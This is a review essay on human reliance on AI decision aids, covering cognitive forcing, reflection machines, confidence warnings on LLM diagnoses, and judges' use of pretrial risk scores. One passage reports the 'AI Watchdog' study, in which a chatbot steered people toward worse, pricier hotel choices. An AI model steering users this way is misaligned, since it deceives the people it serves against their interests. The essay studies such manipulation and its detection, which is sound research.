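Cabitza and colleagues also hope that the design will preserve doctors' sense of agency. Gains in accuracy and confidence do not establish that, since doctors can feel sure of a decision that they took from a machine. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, set out a study that would measure agency directly. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation and its explanation, then five more with two competing diagnoses. For half of the participants one system presents both diagnoses, and for the other half two separate systems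 each argue for their own. After each set of five, participants fill in a questionnaire of 22 statements in three groups:

- influence, or how far the system steered them ("The system restricted my ability to decide as I wanted")
- ownership, or whether the decision felt like theirs ("I felt fully in control")
- responsibility, or whether they would answer for the result ("I am prepared to justify and defend my decisions")

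The study description gives no results because data collection was still under way. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that everyone sees the single recommendation first. Practice or fatigue could therefore explain a difference between the two sets.

Splitting agency into three parts is useful because the parts can vary separately. A doctor who feels steered by the software may still accept full responsibility because the hospital's rules require it. But the questionnaire measures only feelings. The statement "Even without the system's recommendations, I would have reached essentially the same decisions" comes close to asking about effective authority, but respondents have no way of knowing whether it is true. The pro-hoc experiment provides better evidence about effective authority because the doctors committed to an answer before they saw anything from the system. They kept that answer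 in 272 of 288 cases, so the system clearly did not make their decisions for them, but it did not contribute much either.

### Extra effort and unopened evidence

The experiments are also relevant to Miller's two worries about evaluative AI, that it takes extra effort and that people may ignore the evidence. The second worry arose partly because, when Miller and colleagues gave expert board gamers an AI assistant, many players paid little attention to its recommendations, and adding explanations did not help.

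The experiments gave mixed results on whether these tools take more effort to use. People who saw evidence for all three price ranges finished as quickly as those who saw a prediction. Kornowicz's evaluative group took about ten seconds longer per individual than people with a bare recommendation. The gap was widest in the word puzzles, where people took 48.5 seconds without a recommendation and 28.9 with one. An extra 20 seconds is trivial for a rare and serious diagnosis, but it would add more than half an hour to the day of a radiologist with 100 routine images to read. These figures support Miller's choice to limit the proposal to infrequent decisions.

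Longer decisions did not necessarily feel harder. The five groups in Kornowicz's study rated their mental workload similarly. But participants judged only four individuals each, too few to make them tired.

The worry that people ignore evidence is partly justified. In Kornowicz's evaluative group, 57 of 91 people (63%) opened both sets of evidence for every individual, while the rest skipped some despite a cash reward for accuracy. Most people who opened both did so within a few seconds, which is barely enough time to study the first set before opening the second. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of participants who judged claims with the help of an AI prediction opened every available document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. The documents were beside the claim and the explanations referred to them,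 which may have encouraged people to look.

In that experiment, people relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions when they used the evidence. People who open documents may be more careful to begin with, or may open them when they already doubt the advice, so the comparison does not prove that the evidence made them more independent. It does suggest that people can still be willing to check a recommendation that a tool displays, as long as checking takes one click.

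The practical difficulty for a hospital is that a minority of doctors never look at the evidence. A doctor who ignores a recommendation-driven tool still sees its answer in passing, but one who ignores an evaluative tool gets nothing from it. That may be tolerable if the doctor is good at the task alone, but those who need the tool most miss out on its help. The results for trainees with the spine X-rays suggest that looking at the evidence may not be enough for them either.

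### Evidence as a network of arguments

Weight of evidence treats every finding as a separate item that bears directly on a diagnosis. Clinical reasoning usually has more steps. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose to represent this reasoning as a network in which arguments support or attack one another. In their three-layer example, symptoms and test results, such as a high fever or a positive PCR test, support or attack diagnoses, such as viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia or asthma. The diagnoses then support or attack treatments, so each diagnosis is both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence for or against a treatment.

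Each argument and each link starts with a weight between 0 and 1. The software then works through the network, raising each argument's strength for strong supporters and lowering it for strong attackers. In the example, all arguments start at 0.5 and all links at 1, and the final strengths are 0.40 for antiviral drugs, 0.40 for antibiotics and 0.31 for a bronchodilator, which opens the airways. These numbers only illustrate the method and have no clinical basis.

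The network lets a doctor object to a particular step. A doctor who distrusts the PCR result can lower its starting weight and see the ranking of treatments change, or add an argument that the software lacked. One finding can also count against another, so a note that the laboratory mixed up two samples could undercut the test result. Buijsman wanted patients and defendants to be able to dispute an inference even when they accept the facts, and the network goes some way towards this.

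Yin and colleagues also list properties that any such ranking should have. For example, extra evidence for an option should never lower its position, and two options with identical evidence should rank equally. Several existing calculation methods satisfy both conditions, but it is less clear whether any is robust, meaning that a small change in one weight never reshuffles the whole list. Robustness is the most important property for a doctor who has to guess whether to give a cough a weight of 0.5 or 0.6.

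This version outputs a ranked list, which partly restores the recommendation that Miller set out to remove. Yin and colleagues treat the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a busy reader may miss the distinction, as the radiologists' trouble with GPT-4's ranked lists suggests. Letting doctors contest the weights might reduce the influence of the top entry, if they use the option. The proposal is a position paper without a user experiment, and Kornowicz's participants did not always press even the two buttons they had.

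## Tools that delay, question or grade the advice

Evaluative AI prevents over-reliance on a recommendation by not giving one, but users then miss useful advice when the tool is more accurate than they are. Designers can instead keep the recommendation and try to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they see it, questioning them about it, warning them when it is probably wrong, or making its explanation easier to check. If over-reliance falls, people may have become better at spotting wrong advice, or they may just be following less advice, right or wrong.

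### Deciding before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others answered first and could revise after seeing the advice, others waited 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

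| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, with no significant difference between its three versions. But on meals the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also brought no clear gain overall. Going by the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. This loss offset most of what they gained when the AI was wrong. Still, with forcing they followed wrong advice about 16 percentage points less often and right advice only about 5 points less often. This suggests that they became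 somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, although the estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Average ratings for trust and preference were slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. But the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to like and trust the tool least, so a hospital that chose software based on doctors' preferences might reject the safer design. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

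Answering first also leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone, which would help an investigator establish who had effective authority, but the clinician or judge has to make every decision twice.

### Questions about the decision

A reflection machine is a second system that questions a person about a decision they plan to make. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes it as thinking against the doctor, rather than for the doctor as the decision tool does. The paper illustrates the idea with a Dutch tool that uses patients' questionnaires to predict which treatment for chronic low back pain will help.

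In their example, a 40-year-old man has had back pain for over a year. The tool puts his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sends him to a combined physical and psychological programme. The pain persists until a physiotherapist there suspects spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after surgery his symptoms are gone.

A reflection machine would question the surgeon before the referral. Haselager and colleagues want it to ask about the weakest evidence for the planned decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and tests that nobody has done.

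| Basis of the question | Question to the surgeon |
|---|---|
| Weakest evidence for the programme | Why would this programme help with leg pain that goes away after a short rest? |
| Strongest evidence for surgery | The pain spreads to both legs after 500 metres, he leans forward, and walking downhill is harder than uphill. What could explain that? |
| Missing evidence | Would an MRI scan change your plan? |

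The surgeon might then order the scan, or keep to the programme with better reasons. Either way, the surgeon could tell the patient more than the tool's percentage.

To ask about walking downhill, the reflection machine has to connect that symptom with stenosis, and a decision tool with the same knowledge could already have given surgery a higher score. Haselager and colleagues agree that this would have been ideal, but reply that many factors in back pain are hard to quantify. They also warn that a complicated reflection machine could become another black box. Its designers would be among the people who might be to blame for a wrong decision, which could open new responsibility gaps.

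Researchers have hardly tested the idea. The back-pain machine was still hypothetical in 2023, although Haselager and Schraffenberger had helped build an earlier proof of concept. In *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, Fischer (2024) still only hypothesized that the questions would improve reliance, and left open how often a machine can question doctors before it becomes a nuisance. One of Fischer's sample questions is whether the doctor would recommend the same treatment if the patient were two years older, which could reveal an arbitrary age limit in the tool.

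Related experiments have had mixed results. Fischer cites one in which people judged better when the AI phrased its explanations as questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to AI advice, including reflective questions, and found that users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. A machine that argues against every plan could also talk doctors out of good ones. To help doctors tell good plans from bad ones, its questions would have to be harder to answer when the plan is wrong, and only a test with both kinds of plan could show whether they are.

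### Warnings that the advice may be wrong

If a warning showed doctors which advice most needed checking, they could save their effort for that advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 72 physicians trained to use AI. An earlier trial by the same group had found that trained physicians still scored lower when the advice contained planted errors. In the new trial, physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

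One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, for each recommendation, a confidence rating with a traffic light. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% average 75%, so the light is red if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and orange if it is 70%.

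Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over all six cases. The cues might, for example, have made physicians better at spotting errors, or warier of all advice, and either change could produce that average.

| Change in score (points) | Better at spotting errors | Warier of all advice |
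|---|---|---|
| Cases with right advice | 0 | −5 |
| Cases with wrong advice | +15.2 | +20.2 |
| Average if half the advice is wrong | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| Average if a tenth of the advice is wrong | +1.5 | −2.5 |

The two groups would look identical in the trial, but in a hospital with a reasonably accurate tool, the wary physicians would do worse with the cues than without them. The two cues probably work differently. The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same in every case, so it can only raise or lower physicians' trust in all of its advice. The light changes from case to case, so it could help them tell good advice from bad. Because the same physicians saw both cues, the 7.6 points can only be attributed to the two together.

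It is also unclear whose judgement improved the scores. A physician who sees a red light and goes back to the patient's history is exercising judgement, but one who rejects everything marked red and accepts everything marked green has handed over the decision about whether to trust the advice, which was the main task left to a human. The trial gives some reason to think that physicians did more than follow the light. A red light doesn't supply another diagnosis, so they had to find one themselves, and the planned scoring also gave credit for findings for and against each diagnosis. When there are only two options, rejecting one leaves the other, so for a judge, a red light beside a recommendation to release a defendant is close to a recommendation to detain.

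Researchers could test whether physicians defer to the light by deliberately showing a green light beside wrong recommendations and checking whether physicians catch fewer errors than they do with no light. Such false greens may be more common in practice than in the trial, where the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations. Other models may recognise inserted errors easily. But GPT-5.1, one of the three graders, might well repeat an error that ChatGPT made itself, and the other two models may miss some of the same errors.

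A warning can also change what people do without making them more aware of the problem. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, such as a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. They went along with the steering 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the relevant moment. Yet the warning did not make them better at pointing out the manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged any. When people had to write a reply to the warning, they complied with the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not clearly different from the rate without a warning. This is discouraging for reflection machines, which also depend on people answering. *AI Watchdog* describes a monitor that gives such warnings as a second layer of persuasion and calls for independent audits of it. The experiment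 counted only choices that the chatbot had steered, so it can't show whether the warning would also put people off good advice.

Warnings also have to be easy to understand. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed hospital shift planners forecasts of staffing needs with a 95% prediction interval, a band that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The planners often misread the bands and became less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is useful when the forecast is poor, but planners who misread the band will also doubt good forecasts. A traffic light is simpler, but it reduces three models' outputs to one colour.

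### Explanations that are cheap to check

Warnings and questions try to make people check more. Another way is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this account, the tool is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches an error with probability *k*, and catching it is worth *V* to the person. Checking pays if

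*p* × *k* × *V* > cost of checking

Suppose *V* is 100 and *k* is one half. A check is worth 10 on average if the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and 1 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Someone who values the effort of checking at 4 will check the first tool but not the second. This may be why the recruiters in an experiment that Buijsman cites put in less effort when their tool was more accurate. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier or more effective, and people will skip it if reading it takes as much work as doing the task.

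Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted the route, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The explanation made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, where finding the way alone was hard and following the highlighted route was easy. People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for being right and when explanations were easier to follow.

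In an exploratory analysis, the explanations in the largest mazes also raised accuracy. The AI was right 80% of the time, so simply rejecting more of its answers would have lowered accuracy. People therefore seem to have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Clinicians rarely get a signal as clear as a line going through a wall. The highlighted bones in the chest X-ray experiment, for example, did not help them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify.

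The account also predicts that hiding part of a useful explanation should increase over-reliance. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one task, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People over-relied on the AI less with partial explanations than with none, and least with complete ones.

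*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case so far of people getting better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Eighty people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. Each row of the table describes 20 people.

| Shown to participants | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
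|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT's explanations, people accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. Simply following the tool more often could not produce both effects. They also scored above the AI's own 60%, which few groups in these experiments have managed, but still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

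The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Among 27 people who saw the help in stages, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer appeared, then barely changed, to 48.8%, after the explanation, though their confidence rose. In a separate group of 20, people with written explanations agreed with 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. The contrast probably arises because explanations of visual patterns take more effort to check. A reader can compare a logical argument with the question line by line, but has to match a description of a visual pattern against the picture, which is most of the original task.

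Cohen and colleagues found the highest accuracy on the visual puzzles in a calculation they made afterwards. They let the AI's answer stand whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and used the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, against 60.5% for the same people deciding everything themselves. Under this rule, a person in a court or clinic would lose formal authority over the cases the AI decided.

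Extra detail can also discourage checking. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications followed more of the tool's advice, right or wrong. They treated agreement between the verdicts as proof that the tool was right, although it was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Mishra and colleagues had hoped that conflicting verdicts would prompt a closer look, but conflict did not change people's decisions. They suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the tool's reliability. A hospital tool that combines scans with blood tests could have the same problem, because a doctor may take two matching results for independent confirmation.

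### Too short to show habituation

People may get used to any of these designs. After seeing many questions, a doctor might start clicking through them without reading, or might learn over several months which warnings to take seriously. The meal task took about 15 minutes, the maze tasks about 20 and the physicians' session about 75, so these experiments were too short to detect either change.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, but lists a few longer ones. In repeated legal decision tasks, people's trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when errors occurred. Logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time even though they recognised its flaws. Chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use AI feedback. These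 studies mostly concern trust and reliance, and do not establish whether people keep their ability to reason without the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They split the effect of a tool into parts:

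effect after continuous use = effect of first use + habituation effect

The effect of a forcing screen or a traffic light can be split in the same way. If a new warning light raised doctors' accuracy by 8 points on the first day but they gradually stopped noticing it, the habituation effect might be −7 points, leaving a gain of 1 point. A one-session experiment would measure only the initial 8-point gain.

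Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the parts separately by randomly assigning doctors to use a tool throughout, never use it, start at different times or stop at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones on the same date gives the habituation effect. Comparing doctors who have just lost the tool with doctors who never had it gives what they call the skilling effect, which is negative if using the tool has made doctors worse at deciding alone. The skilling effect is probably the most important one to measure for reflection machines, whose inventors hope to protect professional skills.

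## What judges do with algorithmic advice

Many US judges have worked with risk scores for years, so researchers can find habits in court records that a one-hour experiment would not show. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is especially useful to study because its scoring is public, so hidden scoring cannot explain any cases where judges ignore it or follow it into mistakes.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

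In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at the first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. In a trial there, software calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received it in only about half, chosen at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the first randomised field trial of such a tool's effect on judicial decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases, around 40% of those enrolled, and describes its results as interim.

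The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. The software produced a recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so the researchers could measure how often the two agreed without the advice. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Few studies come this close to measuring effective authority. The 5.6 points are a net figure, so the PSA may have changed more decisions than that, including some that moved away from its recommendation. The effect may be small partly because the PSA summarises facts already in the judge's file.

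Showing judges the PSA did not significantly change the number of either kind of error that Ben-Michael and colleagues count, overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. The first kind is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and the second is giving a signature bond to someone who was arrested again. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues (2023) also found no significant effect.

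Following the PSA automatically would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear reduction in new arrests. The data supported the judge's decisions over the PSA's if one unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one new arrest after release. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive, and they did not support the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help, and found only those with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. Showing the PSA only in those cases would reduce errors by about one per 100 cases.

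The PSA's recommendations are harsh partly because of the matrix Dane County uses. A more lenient matrix would produce fewer cash bail recommendations for the same defendants.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

Researchers cannot observe what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid it by estimating the difference in error rates between two groups without estimating either group's rate. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how this works.

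| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 520 | 540 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 180 | 190 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 300 | 270 |

1. Random assignment makes the two groups alike. Apart from chance, each contains the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Call that number *N*. Nobody knows what it is.
2. Some of those *N* people received a signature bond, and the researchers can count them: 520 without the PSA and 540 with it. The rest of the *N* received cash bail unnecessarily.
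3. Unnecessary cash bail therefore comes to *N* − 520 without the PSA and *N* − 540 with it. Subtracting one from the other removes *N*:

   (*N* − 540) − (*N* − 520) = −20

4. New arrests after a signature bond are visible and rise by 10. With the PSA, the judge makes 20 fewer errors of one kind and 10 more of the other, or 10 fewer in total.

If one unnecessary cash bail is as bad as ℓ new arrests, the PSA changes total harm by 10 − 20ℓ in this example, so it reduces harm whenever ℓ is above one half.

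Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA did not make the decisions in any group. Where the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 cases the PSA recommends cash bail and the judge grants a signature bond, so the outcomes under the judge's more lenient choice are known. If 150 of these people stay out of trouble, the PSA was wrong about 150 and right about 50, which gives it 100 more errors than the judge. In another 60 cases the PSA recommends a signature bond and the judge imposes cash bail, so it is unknown how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. The PSA might be right about all 60 or wrong about all 60, so in total it makes between 40 and 160 more errors than the judge. In Dane County the judge was the more lenient of the two in most disagreements,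 so most of the relevant outcomes were known and the range was narrow enough to be useful.

The calculation assumes that whether the judge saw the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. It also grades each decision only by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. Someone who would offend on a signature bond might also offend after paying cash bail, but the method would still count the cash bail as correct.

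### The same risk with and without a recommendation

Most courts introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which of them influences judges. Kentucky introduced them separately. In early 2011, a court employee phoned the judge within a day of an arrest and could mention whether a state checklist rated the defendant's risk low, moderate or high. A law that took effect in June 2011 made reporting the risk level mandatory and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist did not change, and a judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

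Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The law recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, but judges had previously granted it in only 32%. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

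Some of this rise could come from judges who began paying attention to the risk level only when the law required it. Albright therefore looked at the boundary between 13 and 14 points on the checklist, where moderate risk becomes high. Defendants on either side are almost equally risky. Before the law, those just below the boundary were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be spared money bail, probably because of the milder label and shorter criminal records. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points.

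12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

Of defendants just above the boundary, 16% avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not. Albright estimates from the gap there that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions for borderline defendants by 30% to 40%, after allowing for the other 20% of cases.

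This result is the best support outside the laboratory for Miller's claim that a recommendation has an influence of its own, because most of these judges already knew the risk level. The recommendations made the judges more lenient, as the legislature intended.

Risk assessment had a much smaller effect on incarceration than on bail. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose 13 points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Both findings can be true if many of the people who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

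Studies elsewhere are slightly more favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk assessment lowered the odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). At that ratio, courts that would otherwise jail half of a group would jail about 39% of it. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Cover for leniency and for severity

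Albright's explanation for the Kentucky result is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks foolish if that person commits a crime. A judge who is too harsh rarely faces such embarrassment, because nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved. In Albright's model, the judge requires money bail when

cost of detaining / cost of a visible mistake < chance of misconduct if released / chance that money bail leads to detention

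Suppose, using invented numbers, that detaining someone brings the judge 1 unit of criticism, a crime by a released defendant brings 10, and half of those who get money bail stay in jail. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame, halving the criticism for a crime to 5 units, the cut-off rises to 10%. Defendants with a risk between 5% and 10% now go home without paying, though the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

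Recommendations affected judges who already knew the risk level, so they did more than convey information. This does not prove that blame was the reason. Judges may have taken the law as a statement of what the public wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a recommendation as a default that decision-makers prefer not to depart from, whatever their reason. Albright's supporting anecdotes do concern blame. After New York's bail reform, for example, judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

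Algorithmic recommendations should also protect judges from blame for harsh decisions, and elections provide a test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. The tool was no more accurate in an election month, so the judges' reasons for following it must have changed. A high risk score makes release politically riskier for a judge, because an opponent can point out that the judge had a warning.

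Whoever sets the threshold for a recommendation therefore has some effective authority over bail. Albright calculates that a threshold matching Kentucky judges' existing habits would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4, but the state chose 14.

### Overrides and the judges who beat the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how often overrides improve on a tool's advice, using 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city has its own points-based risk assessment. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The tool still affected their decisions, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its advice changed from release to detain.

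Judges who release more defendants will usually see more of them miss court or be arrested again, however well they choose whom to release. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. To do this, they estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had decided, including some whom the judge detained. Their method relies on the court's rota, which assigns similar defendants to different judges more or less at random.

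1. Take all the defendants with scores below some cut-off. Strict and lenient judges release different shares of them.
2. Suppose judges who release 80% see misconduct by 16% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 18%. Extending the line to 100% gives 20%, an estimate for the whole group.
3. A tool that released everyone below the cut-off, and nobody else, would therefore have a misconduct rate of 20%.
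4. Repeat this with other cut-offs until the tool releases the same share of all defendants as the judge in question, and compare the two misconduct rates.

Without an extrapolation like this one, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether every detained defendant would have behaved well or every one badly. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

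On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The better judges were similar to the others in political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They detained more low-risk people after an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

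These results and those of the Wisconsin trial, where the judge outperformed the PSA, can both be right because the two studies measure different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with the recommendations as the county had set them, so an overly strict matrix counts against the tool. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant, so they compare only how well judges and the tool tell risky defendants from safe ones. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still recommend cash bail too often. The studies also cover different tools and courts.

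The mid-Atlantic judges had little chance to learn anything that the tool lacked. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and the prosecutor almost never present. Judges who hear from both sides might override the tool more wisely. The 10% figure shows that discretion can add something even under these conditions. But Angelova and colleagues warn that estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a court could not simply reserve discretion for its best judges.

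### Who gains and who loses

Lenient overrides directly benefit defendants but do some harm to the public. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice had fewer earlier arrests and were less likely to be homeless than those whom judges detained in line with it. The defendants released against its advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those whom judges released on its recommendation.

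Judges overrode the algorithm's advice with harsher decisions more often when defendants were non-white, male, homeless or without a telephone number. These defendants also had more arrests and convictions, so the raw comparison does not establish that race or poverty was the reason.

Comparisons between people with the same risk score are more informative. Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk. At least part of the state's racial disparities therefore came from judges departing from the tool, although a Kentucky Law Journal article, *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, attributes the disparities to the tools. Opponents of judicial discretion could cite Albright's result, but a score can also be biased if police arrest Black people more readily.

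Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where a tool introduced in 2003 recommends low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. Defendants' age, marriage and employment predicted more lenient departures from its advice, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. Some of these departures may be proper, because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame and deterrence as well as risk. Many tools count youth as a risk factor, for example, while a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, in which a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing an aim that the prediction leaves out.

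Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with equal scores. If judges imprison people for good reasons that the score misses, the increase in reoffending would be larger. They also found that the tool's influence declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing their decisions over to the tool.

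Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 studies and found little evidence that risk assessment tools affect racial groups differently, but they noted a shortage of good research. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city were both fairer and more accurate than the tool, so discretion does not have to widen racial gaps.

### The case for more deference

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) provide the strongest argument for letting software do more. They trained a machine-learning model on bail decisions in New York City and simulated what would happen if it chose whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the city could have cut crime (here, mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

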